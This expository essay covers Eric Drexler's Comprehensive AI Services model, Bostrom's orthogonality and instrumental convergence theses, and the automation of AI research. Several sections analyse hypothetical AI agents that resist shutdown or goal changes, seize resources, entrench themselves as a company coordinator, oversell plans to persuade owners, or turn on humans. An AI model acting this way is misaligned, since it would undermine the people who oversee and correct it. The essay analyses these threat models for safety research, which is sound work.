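# Comprehensive AI Services and the open-agency and guaranteed-safe AI designs that followed

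## The single-agent picture of superintelligence that Drexler answered

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how very capable AI could develop. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, published it in January 2019 at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his model, general intelligence is a property of a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a limited job for a client, and no single machine has to possess it. (The Center for AI Safety, also abbreviated CAIS, is unrelated.) Drexler was responding to a picture that was common from roughly 2014 to 2018 in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. In that picture, one system improves itself, becomes far more capable than people, and pursues a fixed goal. Later designs that borrowed from CAIS, including Drexler's own open agency model and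 the proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", were also developed in the context of this picture.

The oldest part of the picture is self-improvement. In the 1960s the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also warned that such a machine might not be docile enough to tell people how to control it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from these passages and points out that later writers added the assumption that a single system does the designing, rewrites itself and acts in the world on its own account. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out the consequences at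 length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and several of Drexler's arguments reply directly to that book.

Drexler (2019) summarized the picture in one column of a table in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides. In this picture, the AI is a distinct agent that judges every action by a single global utility function, seeks resources and autonomy by default, and gets better by improving itself. Its rise is abrupt and unmanaged, and its developers have no earlier experience of anything like it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk with the same title as the later report, Drexler (2018) called this agent "The AI", the one that "gets to decide what the future of the universe looks like". He said that if such an AI is coming, it had better understand what people want, which takes us "off into deep philosophy".

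### Agents and utility functions

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions in the world to achieve goals over time. In 2018 an audience member asked Drexler when a service becomes an agent. He said that nobody had a sharp definition, but that he was inclined to use the word for any system that plans, interacts with the world and is best thought of as directed toward goals. By that test, a self-driving car is an agent and a translation program is not. The worry about superintelligence centres on a unitary agent, which holds the goals, makes the plans and carries them out. Drexler calls its most capable form an "AGI agent", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

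Economists and AI researchers describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes that the agent prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's choices are consistent in a few specific ways (it does not, for instance, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), then some utility function exists whose expected value those choices maximise. The expected utility of an action *a* is a sum over its possible outcomes *o*, with each outcome's utility weighted by its probability:

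EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose that U is the number of paperclips. The machine can make 100 for certain, or it can take a risky action that has a one-in-five chance of producing 1,000 and otherwise produces none. The risky action has an expected value of 200, so the machine takes it, regardless of how the action affects anything other than paperclips.

Drexler emphasized how little the theorem requires. An agent satisfies its conditions if it never does anything, if it is indifferent among all outcomes, or if it acts only once and so cannot contradict itself. The danger arises when the utility function covers the state of the whole world, with no time limit, and the system plans well enough to act on it.

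### Any goal, and the same means

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Most of the field adopted this claim, called the orthogonality thesis. His examples were an AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that calculates digits of pi forever, and one that maximises the number of paperclips in its future.

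Bostrom argued that intelligence would not necessarily lead a system to abandon a goal as pointless as counting sand. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and that skill does not restrict the ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future suffering except when it falls on a Tuesday. We may call that man irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom also argued that even if there are moral truths that any fully rational being would act on, a system could plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them. He allowed some small exceptions. A very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

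The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. Bostrom said less about how likely the bad combinations of intelligence and goals are, though he did think that a simple goal such as counting would be easier to build into a machine than human values. When Drexler presented his ideas at the AI laboratory DeepMind, its co-founder Shane Legg remarked that the usual scenarios assume "superintelligence without common sense". His remark doesn't refute the thesis, since a system could accurately predict that people would be horrified and have no goal to which their horror matters. But it does make it odd to imagine builders who own a superintelligent system and have nothing to consult about what people would object to.

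Orthogonality alone would leave the behaviour of an advanced agent wide open. Bostrom's companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, closes much of the gap: agents with very different final goals will have reason to seek the same intermediate ones, because those help with nearly everything. He credited the underlying idea to two papers of 2008 by Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who had written of "basic drives" in AI systems. Drexler had met a version of it much earlier. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, observed to him in about 1990 that a machine with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom listed five convergent goals, and Minsky's machine has a use for each:

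- Self-preservation. A machine that somebody has switched off cannot improve its chess, so it has a reason to stay on, even if its designers placed no value on its survival.
- Goal-content integrity. If somebody changed its goal to draughts, less good chess would follow, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom thought this more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning makes for better chess. An agent with reliable expert advice may need this less. Bostrom expected it to matter enormously to an agent with fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.
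- Technological perfection. Faster hardware and more efficient algorithms let it search more positions, provided that they are worth what they cost to develop.
- Resource acquisition. More matter and energy mean more computers, and with advanced technology the cost of getting them keeps falling.

Human beings are relevant to the first and last items because, as Bostrom noted in a footnote, they might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. An agent whose goal was to calculate digits of pi might behave well for as long as cooperation served that goal, then stop "instantly" once it expected to get more digits by destroying the human species. Bostrom claimed only that the agent would pursue these means in some form, not that he could foresee its particular acts.

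Readers who took Bostrom's theses as a forecast tended to overlook his qualifications, which matter for what came later. His most dramatic conclusions concern what he called a singleton, a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals. Where several agents of similar power exist, he wrote, strategic considerations complicate the reasoning "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". He also based his argument for self-preservation on the assumption that the agent's final goal "extends some way into the future".

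Drexler focused on the condition about the future. He pointed out that Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and that making it more intelligent would not give it one. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds, then a very high level can serve a goal that ends in a second and a half. Gathering resources or guarding against shutdown would be wasted effort for such a goal. Drexler thus used the orthogonality thesis to limit the scope of Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence.

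Bostrom had already described a case in which a bounded goal does not bound an agent's effort. An expected-utility maximiser aims to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still raise the probability that it succeeded by checking the count, checking again, and then acquiring more equipment to check with. The returns shrink but never reach zero, so the agent never stops. This works only if the extra checking uses up nothing the agent cares about. Drexler's tasks come with limits on time and resources, which make the extra checking a loss. Both men can be right about their own example. On this point, they disagree about which kind of objective real AI systems will have. Arguments about possible agents cannot settle that, and neither man offered experiments on it.

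### Drexler, the institute and the report

Drexler was an unusual person to make this case, since he had made his name with *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992), books about what he later called atomically precise manufacturing, in which arrays of nanoscale devices build products from cheap chemicals by guiding reactive molecules into place. Minsky, who had chaired his doctoral committee, discussed AI safety with him around 1990 and told him to write the ideas up. By his own account, Drexler then put it off for decades. He told an audience in 2018 that for years one could talk about nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that now the reverse was true. By January 2015 he was an academic visitor at the Oxford Martin School, and he later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where his office was across the hall from Bostrom's. Bostrom had founded the institute in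 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects and the risks that could end them, and it closed in 2024.

Between December 2016 and November 2018 Drexler circulated the report in pieces, as a series of Google Docs, largely in response to discussions within the AI safety community. He gave talks on it at OpenAI, DeepMind and his own institute, and to the rationalist community of the San Francisco Bay Area. At the effective altruism conference EA Global in London in 2018, he described it as a skimmable collection of some 30,000 words that would soon become a technical report. On 3 January 2019 he presented the slides with the table at the Beneficial AGI Workshop in Puerto Rico, and the institute published the full text the same month.

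Drexler's report has forty overlapping sections, most with assertions as headings, such as "AGI agents offer no compelling value". In the preface, he apologised for terms that shift from one part to another and for making little effort to credit earlier work, and said he preferred sharing the report to delaying it for months more. Its timing mattered more than its lack of polish, because it came out before OpenAI's February 2019 paper on GPT-2, an early member of the family of language models that later powered ChatGPT. Drexler's evidence therefore comes from the AI of 2016 to 2018: translation systems, game-playing programs, self-driving cars, and software that searches for better neural network designs.

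In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019), an AI safety researcher who had discussed the ideas with Drexler for several months, noted how well they fitted Drexler's earlier career in nanotechnology. Drexler had argued for atomically precise manufacturing over self-replicating nanomachines, and Ngo saw clear parallels with the choice between AI services and a superintelligence that recursively improves itself.

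According to *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), interview notes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Drexler pictured nanofactories of desktop size or larger. Each small mechanism inside one would be specialised for a particular chemical input, for efficiency, and the factory as a whole would be general because it combined many of them. It could make the parts of another nanofactory, but it would make only what somebody had specified in its programming language. The ability to reproduce would therefore belong to an industrial process that people direct, rather than to any one small mechanism. Drexler's 2019 model is close to this, with AI research in place of chemistry, because technology improves itself without any single system having to improve itself.

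This precedent explains where Drexler's confidence came from: he had once before considered a frightening self-propagating machine and concluded that a factory would do the job better. But it is weak evidence about AI, because chemical mechanisms need to be specialised for physical reasons, and thinking may not divide up as neatly. Ngo himself was sceptical about many of Drexler's conclusions.

### Must it be an agent?

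Bostrom opened his 2012 paper with a warning against anthropomorphism. Human minds are a small cluster in the space of possible minds, so nobody should expect an artificial mind to want what humans want. Drexler went further, arguing that minds of every sort are a small cluster in a larger space of intelligent systems, and that the theory's rational agent began as an idealised human decision maker. Removing the human values and limitations from that model still leaves a "mind-shaped slot" in the middle. He said in London that people had settled on the model because, when they first thought about advanced AI, there was none to look at, and the intelligent systems they knew were actors in the world like themselves. By 2018 they could look at AI systems that came out of research and development and performed tasks.

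Drexler expected people to want AI systems that plan and act, and he did not claim that such agents were impossible or safe. He accepted that others had argued persuasively that mind-like superintelligence is an attractor, a kind of system that designers may arrive at on purpose or by accident, but he doubted that it covers anything close to the whole space of possible designs. Under the heading "Must we model SI-level systems as rational, utility-maximizing agents?", where SI stands for superintelligent, he answered no. That left the harder question of what else a very capable AI could be.

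## General intelligence as a set of services

Drexler replaced the single agent with the service, which he defined as a task that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person who wants a letter translated, or another program that uses the system to detect cyclists in camera images. He thought the older vocabulary of goals and utility functions describes an autonomous system that acts on behalf of nobody outside itself better than the word "service" does.

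Drexler equated general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. When people build AI to be useful to them, each new capability is a service it could offer, so general AI amounts to the service of developing new services on request. Comprehensive AI Services is a stock of services that includes this one and keeps growing until it covers practically any task a client might bring. He repeatedly used the word "asymptotically" for this growth, meaning that the stock approaches full coverage but need not reach it.

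He also gave a rough example of a coordinated pool of AI resources that can do theoretical physics and biomedical research, discuss its tasks with people in ordinary language, design spacecraft, and develop the next generation of AI systems. No single component does all of this. He thought most of us would still be inclined to call the pool general, high-level AI, although nothing in it has to resemble a mind.

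### Describing what a system delivers

The idea of a service comes from software engineering. A programmer who calls a sorting routine knows what goes in, what comes out and roughly how long it takes. Someone else can replace the method inside, and the calling program still works. Drexler described a figure-ground reversal in which the analyst starts with a desired behaviour and asks what could produce it, rather than starting with a complicated system and asking how it will behave. The answer is usually a combination of narrower services, some of which only coordinate the others.

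Describing a system by the service it provides does not specify how it works inside, so the system may be an agent. A self-driving car, for example, provides a service and is also an agent by Drexler's own test. CAIS therefore allows for agents as one class of product among many. Drexler denied that progress in AI needs a general, self-modifying agent to drive it, so the existence of useful agents does not refute the model. Calling a system a service does not show that it is safe, since a system that translates well could in principle be doing anything else as well. The case for safety has to rest on how people develop these systems and what tasks they give them.

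### Developing a system and using it

Drexler distinguished learning from performing. People do both with the same brain, often at the same moment, so it is easy to assume that an intelligent machine must too. But we call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because he performs well. An expert on a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems.

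AI developers already routinely separated building a system from using it. Reinforcement learning, for instance, trains a system by trial and error, with numerical rewards that steer the training, but the finished system does its job without receiving any rewards. Each released version can be a fixed piece of software, and a translation program does not need to include the tools that build translation programs. AI systems can also do the building, but it remains a separate job from translating.

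Drexler used fleets of cars to show why this arrangement is more efficient, arguing that a car that learned only from its own driving could not compete with cars that pool their experience. If a thousand cars send their experience to one development centre, the centre collects in a day what a single car would need almost three years to collect. The fleet also splits the cost of training a thousand ways. If the developers correct each new kind of error promptly after it first occurs, each car has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the one that encounters it.

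The safety benefit is that developers can test a fixed version before they release it, and that version then runs unchanged. Drexler noted that builders can still merge the levels. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions already does this to a small degree, even if its underlying network never changes.

### Why the "C" is meant to equal the "G"

On a 2019 workshop slide, Drexler wrote that the "C" in CAIS "does the work of" the "G" in AGI. Suppose a critic claims that an AGI agent could perform some task that CAIS could not. Either the service-building services can produce a system for that task, in which case CAIS covers it, or the services are not yet comprehensive. In the report, Drexler concluded that such a critic has either misunderstood the model or is rejecting it as unworkable or incoherent.

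By the same reasoning, coordinating other services behind a single smooth interface is itself a service, so a customer of mature CAIS might feel that she was talking to one well-behaved AGI. A comprehensive set of services would also include some that nobody should want, such as building a dangerous AGI agent.

Defining general intelligence as equivalent to a comprehensive set of services does not show what engineers can build. Evidence is needed that they can reach full generality by adding and combining services, using no more resources than they would need to build one integrated agent. Drexler argued that an AGI agent must contain the same functions. If it designs aircraft, it must interpret the request, propose designs, simulate them and score them, and building these steps into one system does not remove them. He is right that the functions are the same, but this does not settle whether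 they work better when they share all their information. On that point, his argument relies mostly on good software engineering practice.

### How a request finds its service

In 2018, separate networks recognised faces, played Go and translated French, and Drexler would have been surprised if one design had turned out best for all three. A general AI made of services therefore needs a way to send each request to the right service. Drexler proposes using embeddings, a machine learning technique in which a network converts an item, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of tens to thousands of numbers. The list gives the item a position in a space with that many dimensions, and training puts similar items close together.

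He pictured all possible tasks laid out in such a space, with services covering it as tiles cover a floor. A broad service is a large tile, a narrow one is a small tile, and a bare patch is a task for which nobody has built a service. To place a request, the system compares its vector *q* with the vector *k* of each service. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated directions:

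sim(*q*, *k*) = (*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| |*k*|)

A greatly simplified example has three dimensions, for language, chemistry and vision. A request to translate a chemistry paper has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). A general translator at (1, 0, 0) scores 0.6, and a face recogniser at (0, 0, 1) scores 0. A specialist translator of chemical texts, at (0.8, 0.6, 0), scores 0.96, so it gets the request. In a real system, the dimensions would not have such clear meanings, and developers would train the request and service vectors together so that closeness predicts how well a service will do the job.

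Search on this scale was already practical. Drexler cited an algorithm that could find a vector's hundred nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor. He reported that the Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to match products to customers by the billion.

Drexler imagined that a request no existing service could handle would go to a second layer of systems, which are good at learning new tasks from related ones. Each of these systems covers a much wider range of tasks than an ordinary service, but the first customer has to wait, and somebody has to pay for the data and computation. Requests that this layer can't handle go to a broader and more expensive one, made up of AI research and development systems that search through designs, training methods and data sets until they find something that can do the task. Meeting an unfamiliar request is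 therefore slow and expensive, but it adds to the stock of services.

Drexler separated the picture of services as tiles covering a space of tasks from the mechanism for matching tasks to services, and said the picture would remain useful even if engineers found a better mechanism. As evidence for the mechanism, he cited existing systems that did something similar on a smaller scale, including translation networks that passed fragments of a sentence to specialised sub-networks. Nobody had built a general service this way. Large language models have since covered many tiles at once, with one network translating, writing programs and explaining chemistry. Drexler had found it "difficult to imagine" what it would even mean for a single system to generalise across the whole of human knowledge. The picture can accommodate very large tiles, but his expectation that breadth would come mainly from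 joining narrow parts has held up less well.

### A translator that knows everything

Machine translation was Drexler's main example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. The system takes in text, outputs a translation, and then its task is finished.

Translation is a narrow task that requires broad knowledge. A perfect translator of novels, patents and sports reports would have to understand human motives, chemistry, history and the rules of cricket. Systems of the time were already moving in this direction. Google had trained its translation networks on tens of millions of sentence pairs and reported quality approaching that of average human translators. It then trained one network, no larger than the network for a single language pair, on twelve pairs, with some loss of quality. That network had similar internal representations for sentences with the same meaning in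 different languages, which suggested to Drexler that it had begun to represent meaning independently of any one language.

A version that knew as much as any expert in any field would still have no goal beyond the sentence it was given. If its developers reward speed and efficiency as well as accuracy, spending time on anything else lowers its score.

The safety of the translation example depends on the training objective as well as on the form of the task. A translation affects the world because somebody reads it, and a system that knows enough psychology could choose words for their effect on the reader. Training favours this only if developers reward that effect. Flattery doesn't improve the score of a translator trained to match good human translations, but it does help one trained to maximise the number of returning customers, even though both systems take in text and return text.

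Drexler also noted that nobody had formally defined translation. The training data, scoring and resource limits specified the task well enough. He hoped this would hold for many other tasks, but called their range an open question. This view later became contentious, as the people who proposed guaranteed safe AI wanted a formal specification, at least of what counts as safe.

### Why a bounded task gives no reason to seek power

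The general argument covers far more than translation. It rests on three premises:

1. A system of any intelligence can have a limited goal, and such a goal gives it no use for the convergent ones, such as survival and resources.
2. Developers who optimise for cost as well as quality will squeeze out any pursuit of those, along with the off-task modelling and planning that could lead to it.
3. Practically all the work that people want from AI is limited in this way, or divides into parts that are.

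If all three premises hold, systems with no reason to seek power can provide superintelligent services of every kind. The premise about limited goals is Drexler's reply to Bostrom, and it follows from Bostrom's own theses. The other two, about optimisation and dividing up the work, still need to be examined.

AI safety researchers had usually treated strong optimisation as the source of the danger. Drexler argued that for a limited task it does the opposite. Engineers who optimise a racing car produce something that can't carry forty passengers, and no bus will ever hold the land speed record. In symbols, let a system's score be its quality *Q* minus a charge for the computation *C* that it uses and a charge for side effects *S* that people would care about:

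score = *Q* − λ*C* − μ*S*

Computation that adds nothing to *Q* lowers the score, and the harder developers optimise, the less of it remains. If they want the system to use less computation, they can set λ, the price the score puts on computation, well above the real price. On this account, the components of an AI development system would have no spare computation for planning world domination.

But the penalty removes only what is useless to the task. Drexler expected it to strip out off-task abilities too, so that an efficient translator would never be able to plan a vehicle's path. By his own account, though, translation draws on knowledge of everything, so abilities that look off-task will be useful to it. Training also may not produce the most efficient design. A translator that secretly plans for its own survival wastes resources, so a perfect search over designs would reject it in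 favour of one that only translates. Real training is not a perfect search, and a system may learn some other goal that happens to earn the same score for as long as training lasts. The premise about optimisation doesn't rule this out, though Drexler's recommendations to test systems and watch the traffic between their parts would help to catch it.

To support the claim that work divides into limited parts, Drexler listed the jobs involved in keeping a set of services going: asking users what they want, choosing and configuring systems, supplying them with resources, monitoring quality, pooling data, and upgrading. Each job has an end and a budget. Designing a system for a limited task, on given hardware and within a given time, is also a limited task, and so is designing the system that does that design work.

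Drexler applied the claim to curing cancer, a goal that other writers had used as a warning. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, had imagined a superintelligent system with this goal that might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replied that cancer research in practice consists of laboratory techniques, experiments, biological models, project reviews, funding decisions and clinical care. Law and institutional rules already require human oversight of several of these. He found it hard to imagine how developers would come to hand all of it to one generic system as a single learning task.

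### Tropisms

Drexler expected convergent goals to reappear at the level of the whole economy. He called them tropisms, a term from biology for responses such as a plant bending towards light, which involve no desire.

Each of Bostrom's five convergent instrumental goals has a counterpart among AI services. People scrap software that causes trouble and keep software that serves them, so over time the surviving systems are mostly ones that avoid breaking themselves (missiles are an exception). Security services protect other systems from tampering, but because they are separate from those systems, they also let owners replace the systems they protect. AI research makes successive systems more intelligent, and competition improves hardware and software, through thousands of loosely connected projects that each end. Providers acquire resources by selling something useful, or by theft and fraud.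 The world economy already does all this, and Drexler called it a prototype of a diffuse intelligent system.

Drexler objected to arguments that show a large system tends to grow and protect itself, then treat it as a wilful agent with attributes such as secrecy and long-range plans. Adding that the system would turn itself into an agent to pursue its goals better is circular, because only a system that already had goals in the way an agent does would take that step.

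His objection succeeds against the argument from will, but it is less reassuring about outcomes, since an economy can exhaust a fishery without anyone intending it. A tropism has one advantage over a scheming agent, because it doesn't itself look for ways around a new rule, although individual firms and people will. How dangerous a tropism is depends on whether anyone has the power to correct it.

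### Running a company for ten years

Suppose an owner asks an AI service to run her company at a profit for the next ten years. The job has a client and an end date, so it has the outward form of a service.

Drexler would start by dividing the work. Organic chemistry, finance and customer relations have little to do with one another from day to day, and coordinating them takes only a little of what each specialist knows. Purchasing, pricing and payroll can become separate bounded services. Drexler accepted that AI would make the decisions where speed determines the outcome, as in high-frequency trading. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also "suggest excellent options" for a person to choose from. Human choice need not slow the response to events, because people can choose a strategy in advance. American planners, for example, have worked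 out their nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for a counterstrike at very short notice.

The remaining part is the coordinator that keeps all the others directed at ten years of profit. Suppose it could spend £1 million on making itself hard to replace, by tying contracts and records to its own systems, and that avoiding the disruption of a change of manager would add £200,000 to profits every quarter. A planner whose job ends with the quarter would lose £800,000 on this investment, but a coordinator with forty quarters ahead of it would gain £7 million. Staying in place therefore helps the coordinator do its task, and pressure for efficiency now favours entrenchment. The task's ten-year limit is too distant to remove this incentive the way a translation task's limit of a few seconds does.

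The solution in Drexler's model is to give no system the ten-year objective. One service drafts a plan for the quarter, the owner chooses, and a new service drafts the next plan. This works only if the owner is also careful about how she scores the plans. If she judges each planner by the price the company would sell for at the end of the quarter, that price already includes the profits buyers expect in later years, so the £1 million is again a good investment, even for a planner that will be gone in three months.

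The owner also has to worry about persuasion, for which Drexler proposed a specific remedy. Let *V* be the value of a plan if the owner follows it and *p* the probability that she does. An adviser rewarded for results earns *p* × *V* on average, assuming that a rejected plan earns nothing. For a plan worth £10 million with an even chance of acceptance, that is £5 million. If overselling raises the chance to 90%, the adviser earns £9 million. Developers can instead reward the adviser for the plan's value given that the owner follows it, which is £10 million either way, so overselling gains nothing. The remedy assumes that persuasion doesn't affect which owners accept, since an adviser could still raise its average by frightening off those least able to carry out its plans. Drexler also warned that customers may prefer the more seductive adviser, in which case competition would reward the persuasion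 that careful developers have tried to remove.

So the company can be run as a set of bounded services, if its owner keeps making the strategic choices and scores them carefully. Drexler expected senior people to keep that authority unless somebody more powerful removed them. He also wrote that autonomous corporations maximising profit without constraint could create enormous risks, and he thought it possible or even likely that people would build open-ended money-making agents. Dividing up the tasks doesn't show whether competition from owners who hand over everything would drive the careful ones out of business.

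### Predicting what people would object to

Neither the owner nor a regulator could read every plan closely. The main aid Drexler proposed for them was a service that predicts human approval and disapproval. He started from a remark by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. News, novels, court records, advice columns and moral philosophy contain the reactions of millions of people to real and imagined acts. Developers could train a network on these texts, then invite the public to "fool the AI" with awkward cases and train it on its mistakes.

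Such a predictor would have no goals to pursue. It would estimate how people would judge an action, given a description of the action and its expected results. Other services could use the estimate to discard a plan that involves kidnapping before anybody has to read it. Drexler thought that a model that was unsure whether people would approve of an action might still reliably predict that they would care about it, and that would be a good time to ask a person. He wanted developers to build the predictor separately from the systems it judges so that they could test it by itself. Part of the idea had already worked on a small scale. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues had shown that a system could learn difficult tasks from a learned model of an observer's approval, with no reward written in advance. Chatbot developers later relied heavily on a related method that used people's ratings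 of answers.

Drexler acknowledged two limits. The predictor of human approval judges only foreseen consequences, so it can catch a perverse plan but not an accident. He also thought that, while the standards for a self-driving car may be fairly simple, those for tasks with broad effects on human affairs might be intractable, because people disagree with one another and disapprove of one another's preferences. A third limit follows from his own list of dangers, since predicted approval is a poor guard against harmful products that people welcome.

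### What is happening and what ought to happen

On his slides, Drexler described the model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The descriptive part is that AI advances through research and development, that this work is becoming automated, and that its products perform tasks such as translating, steering cars, recognising faces and beating Go masters. If the trend continues, it leads to comprehensive services. The prescriptive part is that developers should keep to this pattern on purpose, because it lets them set systems to compete with and criticise one another and so avoid the risks of a single self-modifying agent. In the report, Drexler called it fortunate that the two coincide, since developers more readily adopt safety measures that fit what they already do.

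The description and the advice need different evidence. If companies turn to building broad, long-running agents, the description fails, but the advice may be just as good and more urgent. If the description held without exception, nobody would need the advice. Drexler's phrasing often covers both, as when he wrote that very capable services "will (or readily could)" come before very capable agents. Events can refute the forecast that services will come first, but the claim that they readily could would still hold even if everyone developed AI another way.

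Drexler thought somebody would probably build AGI unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to. He forecast only that powerful services would probably come first, and that the world could use them to prepare.

### The risks that Drexler listed

In a section of the report headed "The AI-services model brings ample risks", Drexler first warned that AI services could build dangerous agents for people who could not have built them alone. But he also argued that the same services could help to design, analyse and monitor such agents.

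He then turned to deliberate misuse. Criminals and hostile governments would get the same tools as everybody else. Elsewhere in the report, he gave the example of a badly directed system with full access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet that a company's shares would fall and then plant false news or crash a power grid. Harm can also come without malice, because a service that helps one person may threaten another's job, business or privacy, and both may have legitimate interests. Technical safety work does not resolve such conflicts.

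Drexler worried about addictive products for the related reason that their victims like them. AI already made games more compelling and tuned messages for appeal regardless of truth. He described the chatbot XiaoIce, which its developers trained to form supportive emotional relationships with people and to prolong conversations as much as possible, and said that it did this very well. XiaoIce meets the definition of a service, since each exchange has a client and a measurable result, so bounding a task does not prevent this kind of harm.

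The last risk on Drexler's list is that services that use one another might together begin to behave like an agent with goals that no designer gave them. He conceded that there is "no bright line" between agents and other systems, or between rational pursuit of a goal and reactions shaped by blind evolution. Evolution turned simpler creatures into powerful agents, and a market also selects services, keeping those that spread and dropping the rest. He expected perverse interactions among services to be routine, and he hoped that researchers would learn from the small ones before they met a large one. He asked for engineering studies of how to build stable and transparent combinations of services, and for continued work on the theory of agents, which could help designers recognise when a combination was becoming an agent.

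## Self-improving technology without a self-improving agent

Drexler's model includes AI development as one of its services, which raises the possibility of Good's intelligence explosion. Drexler thought such an explosion was plausible, but he did not think it required a single self-improving machine.

### Research as a list of tasks

On one of his workshop slides, Drexler described research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". In the report he set out the argument in three steps:

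1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The AI research tasks that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. Therefore, advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all AI research tasks.

The conclusion follows, but it depends mostly on the opening premise. Drexler adopted that premise "by hypothesis", as something that anybody who takes advanced AI seriously already believes. A sceptic can reject it by arguing that some part of research needs an insight no machine will have, but somebody who fears superintelligence has to accept it, because a machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at AI research.

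The results of automated research can speed up the next round of research. Drexler's examples, from 2017, were programs that tuned the settings of training runs, discovered new training algorithms, and designed better network components. People still had to define the range of designs for each program to search, and he expected the field to depend on human insight for some time. Even so, he thought partial automation would matter a great deal, because progress often comes from finding which modest new ideas work well together, and that work can be routine.

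How much partial automation helps depends on the work that remains. Computer scientists describe this with Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest goes at its old speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the speedup could not exceed fivefold, so the tasks that are hardest to automate limit overall progress. Drexler's premise is that all tasks can eventually be automated, which would remove this limit, but he assumed nothing about which tasks would be automated first or how soon.

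### Where the improvement happens

Drexler located this feedback in the research system as a whole. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks (standard tests of ability), searching for network designs and designing chips. None of them needs a system that can do everything. Researchers already improve the technology by doing these jobs separately, without any one part of the field improving itself. This can remain true if AI systems take over the jobs one at a time. An AI system that builds other AI systems is then a product of the research and also contributes to it.

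Drexler also argued that a self-improving agent would be strictly harder to build than the research system, because it needs all of that system's functions as well as tight integration, autonomy and the ability to act in the world. He concluded that such an agent could not lie on the shortest path to an intelligence explosion.

The order of events in the usual takeover story also supports Drexler's argument. In that story, a system becomes good at designing AI before it becomes good at modelling the world and planning to seize power. At that stage, its developers would naturally use it for their own development tasks, and they would then have little reason to put the whole process inside one opaque agent.

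But the three-step argument covers only which tasks AI can do, not how many systems will do them. One system might do them all, as one scientist can write a program, run the experiment and judge the result. The argument also doesn't show that the tasks will be bounded, because "improve the next model" can be a job with a week's budget or a standing instruction with no end. Drexler relied on engineering practice to argue for separate systems with bounded tasks. He expected developers to go on building and testing components separately, and he thought automation was unlikely to break up the existing structure of research.

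In comparing difficulty, he also assumes that a broad system is harder to build than the narrow ones it would replace. But if the easiest way to get a good automatic programmer is to train one large network on nearly everything, that network will be broad without any added effort, and building a specialised tool would take extra work.

### People outside the fast loop

One common worry was that competing developers would take people out of research to go faster. Drexler answered by separating basic research from applications. Basic research produces algorithms, training methods and tools that can go straight back into research, so the cycle can run very fast. An application such as a medical adviser affects people directly, and its developers need to consult people at length anyway because the purpose of the work is to serve them.

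He then distinguished participating in the loop from guiding or monitoring it. Suppose a system tests thousands of training algorithms overnight. A researcher who must approve every test is participating, and slows the system down. One who chooses the objective in the evening and examines the best algorithms in the morning is guiding it without slowing it down. Another might monitor the flow of information, the use of computing power and the abilities of the finished components, and intervene if something looks dangerous. Drexler concluded that developers could run basic research at full speed and still keep the human roles that matter for safety.

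This assumes that research inside the fast loop has no direct effect on the world. An algorithm by itself has none, but a system that tests algorithms may well have some if it can write and run programs on computers connected to the internet. Drexler also left open what the monitors should look for, and expected experience and safety research to supply the answer.

### How much research AI now does

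By 2026 the leading AI companies had automated much of their own research. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing the company's filing for its stock-market flotation, reports that the share was over 90% in September and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

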